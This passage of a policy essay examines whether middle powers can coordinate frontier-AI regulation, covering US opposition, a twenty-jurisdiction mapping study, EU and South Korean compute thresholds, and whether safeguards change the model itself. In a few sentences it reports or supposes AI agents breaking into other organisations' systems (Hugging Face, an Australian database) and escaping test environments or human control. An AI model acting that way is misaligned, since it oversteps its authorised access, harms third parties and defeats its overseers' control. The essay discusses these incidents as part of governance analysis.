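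There is good evidence that Washington objects to European digital rules, but less evidence that frontier labs can direct those objections as they wish. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* cites a Reuters report that the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act after resistance from large technology companies. It also found that some people inside the Commission and member governments supported the pressure. The delay concerned high-risk uses such as hiring software and left the duties on frontier models in place. In April 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed "90 percent of issues" in cooperation on AI on one EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large online platforms.

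Labs also differ in how much help they could expect. Leicht remarked that some may have better standing with the administration than Anthropic does. A lab that had passed a test might want it enforced against a rival that had not.

The inequality from the case for pooling markets shows what follows if Leicht is right about lobbying. Suppose Anthropic would lose $5 billion a year if excluded, which is the lower estimate, and sees an even chance that regulators would go through with it. Anthropic should then accept any rule that costs less than $2.5 billion. But if $100 million of lobbying would bring in the US government and cut the chance of exclusion to 10%, Anthropic could expect to lose only $600 million by refusing, including the lobbying. It would still accept a $200 million testing programme, but it would fight a rule that cost $1 billion. These figures are invented, but they suggest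 that Leicht's argument is much stronger against expensive rules than against cheap ones.

Leicht comes close to granting this when he discusses the EU's code of practice. He says the AI Act's weaknesses apply least to its rules on general-purpose models, and he calls the code's safety and security chapter a very effective way to implement them. He doubts whether Europe would enforce the chapter if it began to hurt, and whether it adds enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort. The chapter does add something to SB 53, because it requires reports to a regulator that can act on them. A European duty would also survive if an American judge struck down the Californian one, which matters because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

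The risk of defection also depends on what the coalition demands. If a lab agrees to a shared test, every member keeps access to the model and none gains much by leaving. Defection becomes attractive when the lab refuses, or when the US government offers one member a better deal. This might seldom happen if the demands are modest, but it would probably happen at once if the coalition wanted labs to slow down.

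Leicht's claim about reputational harm is harder to assess. He cites no poll or vote, and he says the most damaging perception, that the movement is trying to get around American voters, has not yet spread. California and New York have both passed laws on frontier AI despite the charge that such rules are European. They might have passed stronger laws without that charge, but there is no way to check.

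He thought middle-power governments would be very sceptical of spending their influence on a global mission, but since January many of their leaders have signed the September Call. They did not promise to pass any laws, so his doubts about enforcement remain untested.

Priorities depend heavily on which danger one fears most. Better cyber defences would help against attacks by criminals or escaped AI agents, but they would do much less if a system escaped human control and was more capable than the people defending against it. Someone who thinks that outcome likely could accept all of Leicht's doubts and still prefer a small chance of changing how labs train their models. Leicht knows that some advocates consider preventing extinction every country's first national interest, but he says none has had much success persuading others.

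### The objection from Washington

American officials go further than Leicht and say that foreign governments have no right to do this. President Trump complained in a February 2025 memorandum to his cabinet, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion*, that other governments had "exerted extraterritorial authority over American companies" and taken revenue that should benefit the United States. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that month that some governments were considering putting more pressure on American technology companies. "America cannot and will not accept that," he said, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*.

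By 2026 US officials were also asking other countries to regulate AI less at home. In June Helberg rejected a global framework for AI and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports his speech, in which he said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asked G20 ministers to adopt the "Carolina Principles". Countries that sign agree to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reports a White House official's statement that the United States would also press them not to create new bodies to oversee AI. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any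 form of globalist regulation," and said the United States would not allow it. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) notes his fear of losing ground to China.

These statements mix a complaint about authority with a prediction about innovation. The complaint about authority is weak against ordinary conditions of sale, since every country decides which medicines and cars people may sell on its territory, and the United States claims control over Dutch machines that contain American parts. It is stronger against a rule on how a lab may use an unreleased model in San Francisco, because people there cannot vote for the legislators in Brussels. But an accident at the lab could also harm people in Brussels, who have no vote over its regulators.

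The charge of unfairness has some basis, since nearly all the companies that a rule on frontier models would cover are American. Covering every country's models, as with the levy, would answer that charge. The prediction that regulation slows innovation would still need an answer, since it concerns costs and benefits and would apply equally to a law passed by Congress.

It is unclear how long the United States will hold this position. In the same Shenzhen speech, Trump called AI almost completely good but said that people must manage its bad elements very carefully. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that wants the world to follow its AI policy while its own members disagree about it. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) points out that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounds more concerned than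 Trump, who wants to leave AI "exactly where it is". A coalition starting work now would still have to plan for American opposition.

### Replies to Leicht

*Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a Canadian's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people concerned about AI risk, largely agrees with Leicht. Its author had come to feel that the only way to contribute was to get a job at an American organisation, and thought Leicht's essay offered a goal that matched what Canada could do. The post offers little independent evidence for Leicht's premises, and its author asked readers to point out problems with them. It does support his claim that the movement has neglected capable people outside the United States.

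Someone who discusses AI with Nigerian officials wrote a more critical reply. According to the writer, those officials respond poorly to warnings about human extinction, which they see as a remote Western worry, but respond at once to the fear that Nigerian work and data will enrich San Francisco while Nigeria bears the disruption. This fits Leicht's view of how to persuade governments. But the writer denied that countries must choose between national interest and global safety, because an official who understands how AI systems fail can both protect Nigerians and contribute more to international talks. The writer also objected that Leicht has in mind countries with money, technical staff and some access to decision-makers, whereas Nigeria must first gain that access before it can decide how to use it.

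This reply exposes a weakness in Leicht's argument about trade-offs. Money spent on a campaign in Brussels is not available for cyber defence, but much of the necessary expertise serves both purposes. An engineer who can find out whether a model helps with cyberattacks can advise both a hospital and a treaty negotiator. The two aims conflict more clearly when a government bargains with Washington, because it may have to choose between asking for access to models and asking for limits on them.

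Forethought accepts Leicht's case for securing access but would use the resulting strength to bind the United States later. Middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they could while AI advanced rapidly, partly by insisting on the same commercial terms as American companies. They would then use that leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refused to help the United States or China disempower them. This demand concerns how a lab trains its most powerful model, so it would bind the lab in the most ambitious sense. By then, on Leicht's account, the gap in power might already be very large.

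In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's later essay on the $500 billion joint model as the best work on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. If only an enormous project counts as serious and governments will not pay for one, they have an excuse not to act. The same danger arises with regulation, since proof that a coalition cannot stop a lab from training a model might discourage the coalition from asking the lab for a test result.

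### Bringing in Washington and Beijing

Other sceptics want international rules but doubt that middle powers can make them work alone. In the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its 2027 G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but says it needs the United States and China on board. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, also considers regulation urgent and expects that Europe will have to follow the American lead, according to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). Neither view is a reason for middle powers to stop working together, and in October Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help them coordinate.

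Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that the prime minister presents the UK as an "honest broker". His proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reports, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The details are still to come, and a Foreign Office minister told MPs on 27 November that the government would publish its G20 priorities after the December summit in Miami (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

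The G20 includes both countries that host frontier developers, as well as India, Brazil and South Africa, so an agreement there would avoid many of the weaknesses of a middle-power declaration. But the G20 works by consensus, so Washington or Beijing can block a text or remove its substance. Their leaders were far apart in Shenzhen. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Burnham also faces pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico.

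Britain has weakened its position by putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, a choice described in Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If Britain waits for consensus, the United States can delay British legislation by refusing to agree. A broker with a law ready to pass could offer both sides to adjust it to match a common standard, and could fall back on that law if the talks failed.

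Middle powers could also test models or check whether others were keeping their promises. In April 2026, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said the country would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, but insisted that this should not be seen as weakening its relationship with the United States. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) adds that Britain's AI Security Institute had attracted interest from other countries. Such an evaluator can produce evidence that Washington finds useful, so it is less likely to provoke retaliation than a regulator that can fine American companies.

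The case for middle powers as verifiers is that the United States and China would not trust each other's inspectors. Nuclear disarmament offers a partial model. From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. They developed an instrument that measured radiation from a sealed container and showed only a pass or fail result. Inspectors might similarly run agreed tests on a lab's own computers and take away the results but not the model. China might object to British inspectors because of Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States. Both sides might find inspectors from Singapore easier to accept.

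Verifiers cannot start work until there is an agreement to verify, and the United States and China have so far reached only a narrow one on AI incidents. Evaluators can start sooner, but unless a law requires testing, a lab that dislikes an institute's findings can stop giving it early access to models.

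## How far the rules of middle powers agree today

Few middle powers have a law that would stop a lab from withdrawing its cooperation in this way. The best evidence is an August 2026 working paper in which Schwab and colleagues map the rules of twenty jurisdictions provision by provision. They found that governments address much the same subjects but rarely place a legal duty on the company that builds a model. A coalition that wanted to make a single demand of labs would have to write most of it from scratch.

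### How the mapping works

The sample consists of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, ranging from Japan and Germany to Kenya and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a narrower class such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a danger particular to such models. They used only original texts, not summaries or press reports. They excluded defence and national security because outsiders cannot tell whether a rule in those areas is missing or just unpublished.

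The researchers then sorted the provisions into four areas that follow a model's life cycle. Systemic risk assessment covers duties to work out what serious harm a model might do. Evaluation and verification covers tests of the model and checks on its developer's claims. Prohibitions covers bans on a use, a capability or an outcome, along with any arrangements for detecting breaches. Incident reporting applies once serious harm has occurred.

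For each provision, they recorded who bears the duty and what legal force it has. They recorded an absence when a completed search found nothing in one of the four areas, and 205 of their 587 records are absences. These records can show, as far as a careful search allows, that Canada imposes no duty to report serious AI incidents, which a list of existing laws could not show.

### Many provisions, few duties on labs

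Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are legally binding. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea eight. Seven other jurisdictions account for the remaining 21.

The paper counts ten jurisdictions with no binding provision, which slightly overstates the gap. France and Germany are among the ten because they have added no binding rules of their own, but the EU's AI Act applies in both. The United Arab Emirates appears to be another, although a financial free zone in Dubai has binding rules. The other seven are Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland.

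Most of the binding provisions apply to someone other than the lab. Brazil's cover topics such as AI in the courts and synthetic material in election campaigns. All 12 British provisions come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Governments mostly gave AI oversight to existing bodies. Of the 144 public bodies in the study, 113 existed before they took on a role in AI, and they have power over local banks, platforms and public offices. Schwab and colleagues say that these governments have already made the shift Leicht recommends, from governing models to governing their use.

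The gap is widest in evaluation. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on tests and checks, but only six are in binding law. Two of the six set up institutions without requiring anyone to test anything. Another covers assessments that the EU's AI Office carries out, and another requires audits of AI in Brazilian courts. By the paper's count, that leaves one EU provision and one South Korean provision that apply to the company that built the model.

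The non-binding provisions would not form a common test either. Ninety of the 136 involve self-assessment, and most name a type of test without specifying what result would count as a failure. Only two mention human uplift tests, which measure how much more a person can do with the model's help than without it. A regulator would need this measurement to judge whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build.

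Incident reporting is rarer still, with 27 provisions. Only three combine a deadline with a consequence for missing it. Two are in EU law, and the third gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report problems with their own AI. Only the EU legally requires providers of models or AI systems to report incidents. No single body is responsible for combining reports from different companies, so a fault that did a little damage in each of ten countries might look minor in all of them.

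The study also found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban a capability. Just one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking ability. Advocates of a coalition worry most about these dangers, but there are almost no existing bans on them to align.

These counts have several weaknesses. The study records what documents require, not whether anyone obeys them. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's score of zero binding provisions makes its rules look weaker than they are. Because the team usually created one record per section, a law with many sections scores higher than a short, strict one. The four areas draw heavily on EU law, which helps the EU score highest. The sample is hand-picked, so its percentages do not describe middle powers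 in general.

Translation may also have introduced errors, because the team had no fluent reader of Korean, German, Arabic or Hebrew and relied on AI translation with further checks. Anthropic's Claude helped to extract 471 of the 587 records, each of which a researcher then compared with the source. Some findings are already going out of date. Australia has since begun work on a law that would make risk assessments and incident reports compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026).

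### Does South Korea make labs test their models?

The paper contradicts itself on South Korea. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its section on evaluation counts Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act on AI as such a duty. A coalition could start from two existing laws that require labs to test their models if the section is right, but from only one if the abstract is right.

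The Korean text supports the abstract. The heading of Article 30 of the amended act, which comes under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), refers to "support" for verifying and certifying the safety of AI. Most of the article allows the minister to help organisations that run voluntary checks, for instance by supporting research and equipment. However, one paragraph requires businesses that develop or provide "high-impact" AI to make an effort to obtain verification or certification beforehand.

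This paragraph is part of a binding statute and covers some developers, which probably explains why the researchers counted it. But it would be hard to prove that a company had not made an effort, and the act sets no fine for breaching Article 30. High-impact AI is also defined by its use, such as in hiring, lending and medical devices, so a general-purpose model does not qualify simply by being powerful.

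Article 32 of South Korea's act is much more important for labs. It requires companies whose AI systems are trained with more than a set amount of computing to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also have a way of responding to safety incidents and send the ministry the results of their work. A lab would probably run tests to meet these requirements, but the act lets the lab choose which ones. Both the EU and South Korea therefore require a risk assessment, but the EU is the only jurisdiction in the study that legally requires a developer to test its model.

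### One model, two thresholds

Those two risk assessment duties apply to different models. Both laws measure a model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Engineers often estimate this as

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens of training data needs about 3 × 10^25 operations.

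The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations must therefore notify the European Commission and accept extra duties unless it can show that the model is an exception. The same model falls below South Korea's limit of 10^26. South Korea's rules cover a model above that limit only if it also meets two further conditions, one about how advanced it is and one about how severe its risks are.

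| Training compute | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models | Outside the high-performance class |
| 3 × 10^25 | Presumed to carry systemic risk; the developer may contest this | Outside the high-performance class |
| 2 × 10^26 | Presumed to carry systemic risk; the developer may contest this | In the class only if it meets both further conditions |

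Some well-known models may have fallen between the two limits. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 did, in which case it would have been subject to the EU's strictest duties but not to South Korea's.

A lab can easily obey both laws. Every model above South Korea's limit is also above the EU's, so a lab that has done the EU's risk assessment has probably done most of what South Korea's law requires. The mismatch mainly reduces the two governments' leverage. If OpenAI refused to assess a model between the two limits, it would risk its European sales but not its Korean ones.

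Most other jurisdictions have no numerical threshold to align. Seventeen of the twenty define general-purpose AI or some part of it, and 15 of those rely on a written description or on the type of content a model produces. Of the 52 definitions in the study, 27 are of generative AI and only eight use the term general-purpose AI. Singapore's framework, for example, would cover a small image generator but could miss a powerful model that did not generate content.

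Even if governments set the same computing threshold, they would have to agree on what counts toward it. The EU's guidelines count computing used to create artificial training data. A government that counted only the main training run could reach a much lower total for the same model.

### Six jurisdictions compared

The six jurisdictions whose combined market was part of the case for pooling differ in their thresholds and even more in their penalties. The table leaves out general laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, which apply to labs almost everywhere.

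| Jurisdiction | AI-specific duties on a model developer | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic-risk models, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | December 2026 |
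| South Korea | Risk assessment and incident response for the high-performance class; transparency duties for generative AI | 30 million won (about $20,000), with a grace period until at least January 2027 | Ministry of Science and ICT | November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | None; labs may submit models to the AI Security Institute | None | None for models | July 2026 |
| Canada | None; a voluntary code | None | None | July 2026 |
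| Japan | None, apart from conditions for selling to the government | Loss of the contract | The ministry buying the system | July 2026 |
| Brazil | None in force; a bill is before the Chamber of Deputies | None yet; up to R$50 million per violation in the Senate's text | None yet | November 2026 |

The European Union's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now inspect a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

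The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their testing and safety duties. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could help it learn about models that labs use only internally.

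The maximum fine depends on a company's turnover in the previous year. For Anthropic, it would be about $138 million in 2026, based on 2025 revenue. It would rise to more than $850 million in 2027, because the company brought in about $28.6 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone.

The AI Office's staff is small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, found that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. In Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU learned about it from a company blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively.

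The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has weakened some parts of the Act and strengthened others. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It also added a ban, effective this month, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Some companies must now report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

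The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail about how. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that describes how to identify risks, set limits, run tests and report to the AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, and most of the leading American labs have signed.

The code has less legal force than its detail suggests. Article 55 of the Act lets a developer rely on the code to show that it has met its duties. But Schwab and colleagues point out that only a harmonised standard, a technical standard published in the EU's Official Journal, creates a legal presumption that a developer has complied. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for every developer, including those that had not signed it.

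The Commission would therefore have to show that a lab had breached the Act itself, not just the code, before fining it. A signatory that ignored its commitments would find it harder to defend itself, and the Commission can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A lab that has not signed must still meet the same duties and explain how it has done so.

This arrangement is useful to a coalition because parliaments did not write the code, which makes it much easier to revise than the AI Act. Governments elsewhere could also ask labs to follow the code without adopting the Act, though they would not gain the EU's power to fine labs.

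South Korea's Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Foreign AI companies operating in the country must appoint a Korean representative (CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). This gives officials someone to contact, but they have little leverage over a lab. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, and the maximum fine of 30 million won is about what Anthropic earned every ten seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The ministry can also order a company to stop or correct a violation, which could matter more than the fine if the ministry were willing to keep a model off the market.

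The law is also hard to apply. 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that, ten months after the law took effect, critics were still complaining that it did not make clear which company had to do what. They also found the procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims inadequate when an AI system acts on its own and causes harm.

**The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan** have built up the ability to test models but do not require labs to take part. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests only models that companies choose to submit. It tests them for dangerous capabilities and checks whether their safeguards work.

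Canada's proposed AI and Data Act died when Parliament ended its session in January 2025. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect the government to propose another general law, because it wanted to help companies commercialise AI. The expert also said Canada's voluntary code had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

Japan imposes some requirements on AI labs through public procurement. Its 2026 guideline requires checks on a generative AI system before release and again after a major update to the model. A lab that wants to sell to Japanese ministries has a reason to comply, but one that sells only to private companies can ignore the guideline.

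Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies postponed a vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its provisions on payment for copyrighted work.

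The Brazilian bill would require providers to assess and test their systems and report serious incidents. It would bring Brazil's rules closer to the EU's than those of any of the other four, but it would let regulators set the deadline for incident reports. The bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have not passed either. Chile's has been before its legislature since 2024, and two experts there did not expect it to go further in its present form.

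### What alignment would require

Members of a coalition would need a common definition of the models it covers, a common threshold, a common incident report and a way to accept each other's tests. Governments could make progress on all four without new statutes, but they could not create new duties for labs that way.

The definition of a general-purpose model is the easiest part of the rules to share, but the least useful by itself. Britain, Canada and Japan could adopt the EU's definition in their guidance and purchasing rules immediately. This would make later laws easier to align but would impose no new duties on labs. Where a statute already defines the term differently, officials could interpret that definition in guidance, but courts would make the final decision on its meaning.

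The EU and South Korea could agree on a threshold without passing new laws. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, though the European Parliament or the member states can block it. South Korea's government can amend the enforcement decree that sets its threshold. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would match South Korea's and California's laws and might please the US government, but some capable models would no longer fall under the EU's presumption. If South Korea lowered its threshold to 10^25 and dropped its two extra conditions, the combined rule would cover more models, but this would cause a dispute with companies that had planned around the present threshold.

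Sharing incident reports would be useful even before the members had identical laws. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has proposed 29 items that a report should contain, and regulators could build a common form from them. The AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, if a lab told the Commission's AI Office that its agent had broken into an Australian database, the Office could warn the Australian government without waiting for the lab.

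Schwab and colleagues suggest that information could also go the other way: a country without powers over labs could keep its own database of incidents and pass them to the AI Office, which can investigate. This would give Britain or Canada some influence over a developer through the EU's powers, though they would depend on European officials to act. Either country would probably still need legislation to put labs under a legal duty to report. South Korea may be able to add such a duty by regulation, since a draft notice for its high-performance class was out for consultation in July.

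Mutual recognition of tests faces a more basic obstacle. When the EU and Japan accept each other's tests of electrical equipment, each side has a legal requirement for the test to satisfy. Britain, Canada and Japan have no such requirement for frontier models, so Britain, for example, has no required test that a lab could skip by passing one in the EU. Governments could start with public purchasing, where they can set conditions without a new statute. Japanese, Canadian and British ministries might agree to accept the same set of test results from a lab.

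The AI Office could also use foreign testers, since the Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. METR already helps the office develop methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. Bringing in Britain's AI Security Institute would combine British technical skill with the EU's power to act on the results. The two sides would have to agree on who could see the lab's confidential information, and labs might withdraw some of the voluntary access they now give the institute if they saw it as a branch of a foreign regulator.

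More strategies, declarations and institutes would be poor evidence that rules were converging. Britain has 16 documents in the study, and none binds a model developer. A second country legally requiring model tests, with a fine large enough to affect a lab, would be much better evidence. So would the EU or South Korea changing its threshold so that the strictest duties in both places covered the same models, or two regulators accepting the same incident report. Mutual recognition would be real once a regulator restricted a model because of another member's test, since that regulator would be trusting the test enough to defend it against the lab in court.

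## Whether labs change the model or only the local product

A rule that several regulators would defend in court may change only what a lab does in their markets. Compliance is divisible when a lab can meet one jurisdiction's rules with local paperwork, features or blocks, without changing the model elsewhere. If most compliance is divisible, a coalition can protect its residents from a chatbot's bad advice but not from dangers that cross borders, such as a pathogen designed with the American version of a model.

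### Two readings of the EU's code

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, argued in an April 2026 article, *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, that AI rules spread abroad less easily than privacy rules. In Schwab and colleagues' summary of his reasoning, companies complied with the GDPR by rebuilding the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had no reason to run systems with weaker protections elsewhere. But an AI company that has already paid to train a model can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, at little extra cost.

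M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, had reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. Iradukunda argued that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, not to the products built on it. Companies that sign the code will follow it everywhere, on this argument, because customising a model for each market is expensive. Leicht shares this premise, despite his doubts about European enforcement.

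The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Reducing the risks of these models may require changing the models themselves, and European rules could then shape practice worldwide if the EU specified them early enough. That would be hard, because labs choose training data months before a release. In September 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found that many issues most important to AI providers were still unclear.

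The disagreement is about where a lab puts its safeguards. A lab can turn a filter on or off in each country, but every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

The code allows safeguards that change the model and safeguards that change only the local product. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists cleaning the training data and releasing a model in stages as examples. Cleaning the data changes every copy of the model, while a lab can stage access separately in each country. The code also allows filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Iradukunda is therefore right that the code's risk assessment applies to the model, but a lab can sometimes reduce the risks without changing the model.

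Once a lab has decided to comply because exclusion would cost it more, it must still choose between selling one version and selling two. It will sell one version everywhere when

**K > G**

where K is the yearly cost of making and maintaining a second, unrestricted version, and G is the extra profit from selling that version outside the coalition. Suppose a restriction on biology would lose a lab $100 million a year in profit from researchers elsewhere. If the lab teaches a finished model to refuse certain requests, the unrestricted version already exists as an earlier stage of the same model. Maintaining it might cost $10 million, so the lab would sell both. If it removed the dangerous material before the main training run, an unrestricted version would need its own run. At $500 million, that would not be worthwhile, and Americans would get the restricted model too. These numbers are invented,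 but they point to a drawback of letting labs choose their own methods, which is that a lab can choose one it can easily undo for other markets.

A lab might prefer a single version anyway, because two versions would have to be tested separately after every update. A company would also have trouble defending itself before an American jury if it had sold Americans a model it considered too dangerous for Europeans.

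### Which duties travel

Documentation is Christoph's best example. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories keep documents for models distributed within the EU, so a model sold only elsewhere needs none. But labs may use the same paperwork in other countries if regulators there find it useful. In an earlier article, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagined a compliance team deciding whether to write its safety report for Brussels alone or for several governments. If the EU's AI Office required a standard summary of which version the evaluators tested, how much access they had and what methods they used, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could judge the results without repeating the work. If the office accepted reports in any form, the team might end up writing five. A common format would give other governments better evidence,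 but it would not make the model safer.

Testing before release is harder to confine to one market, because a lab that finds a danger while testing for one market then knows about it in all of them. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, though it allows exceptions, such as when a model is no riskier than one already assessed. But the European duty still lets a lab launch in the United States first and finish its tests before a later European launch. The lab can also respond to a bad result with a filter that runs only in Europe.

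Labs file incident reports with local regulators, but the faults they describe may be worldwide. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, the lab has to tell the AI Office only because of European law, but its engineers will probably fix the model or the software around it for all customers. Christoph wants regulators to use these reports to improve future tests, as aviation authorities do. Lessons from one accident would then be applied to models that do not exist yet.

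Protecting the weights from theft is the clearest case of a duty that a lab cannot confine to Europe. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights would still be exposed if a lab secured its servers in Frankfurt but not those in Virginia. It is less clear how much security the code adds, since labs already want to keep their weights from competitors. The code lists only insiders and non-state outsiders as threats, which leaves labs some choice about how well to defend against foreign intelligence services. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepted in 2025 that signatories might need time to implement the security measures.

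The code also affects how a lab organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a lab must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and give the people responsible enough money, information and computing power. A lab could respond by only hiring a European compliance officer, but if it gives a senior manager real authority over a model's risks, that manager's decisions will affect customers worldwide.

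Whether a ban on a capability changes the model or only the local product depends on how the lab removes the capability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on that subject. A lab that used this method would have to train again to offer an unfiltered version. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them, so a lab whose model can search the web would need other safeguards too.

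Sexual images of real people are harder to prevent this way. A model that has learned to draw faces and swimwear can combine them, even if its training data contained no sexualised pictures of that person. The obvious remedy is to block requests and check the generated images, which a lab can do country by country.

### Who signed the code, and what changed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported. No leading Chinese lab is on the list.

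Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence that a lab changed anything. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, mention possible reductions in audits and easier information requests as reasons to sign. xAI accepted the chapter with the most demanding safety measures but rejected the ones on transparency and copyright. This is curious, since refusing a chapter does not free a company from the law, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out.

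Labs' published safety frameworks would be better evidence. California's SB 53 has required these since January 2026, so a framework published after that date does not by itself show European influence, though the EU's code goes further than SB 53 in some respects.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Must be public | Goes to the AI Office; a public summary where needed |
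| Outside evaluation | Lab must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions |
| Harmful manipulation | Not among the catastrophic risks | One of four risks that labs must always assess |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Security of weights | Lab must describe its practices | Lab must set a security goal and meet it |

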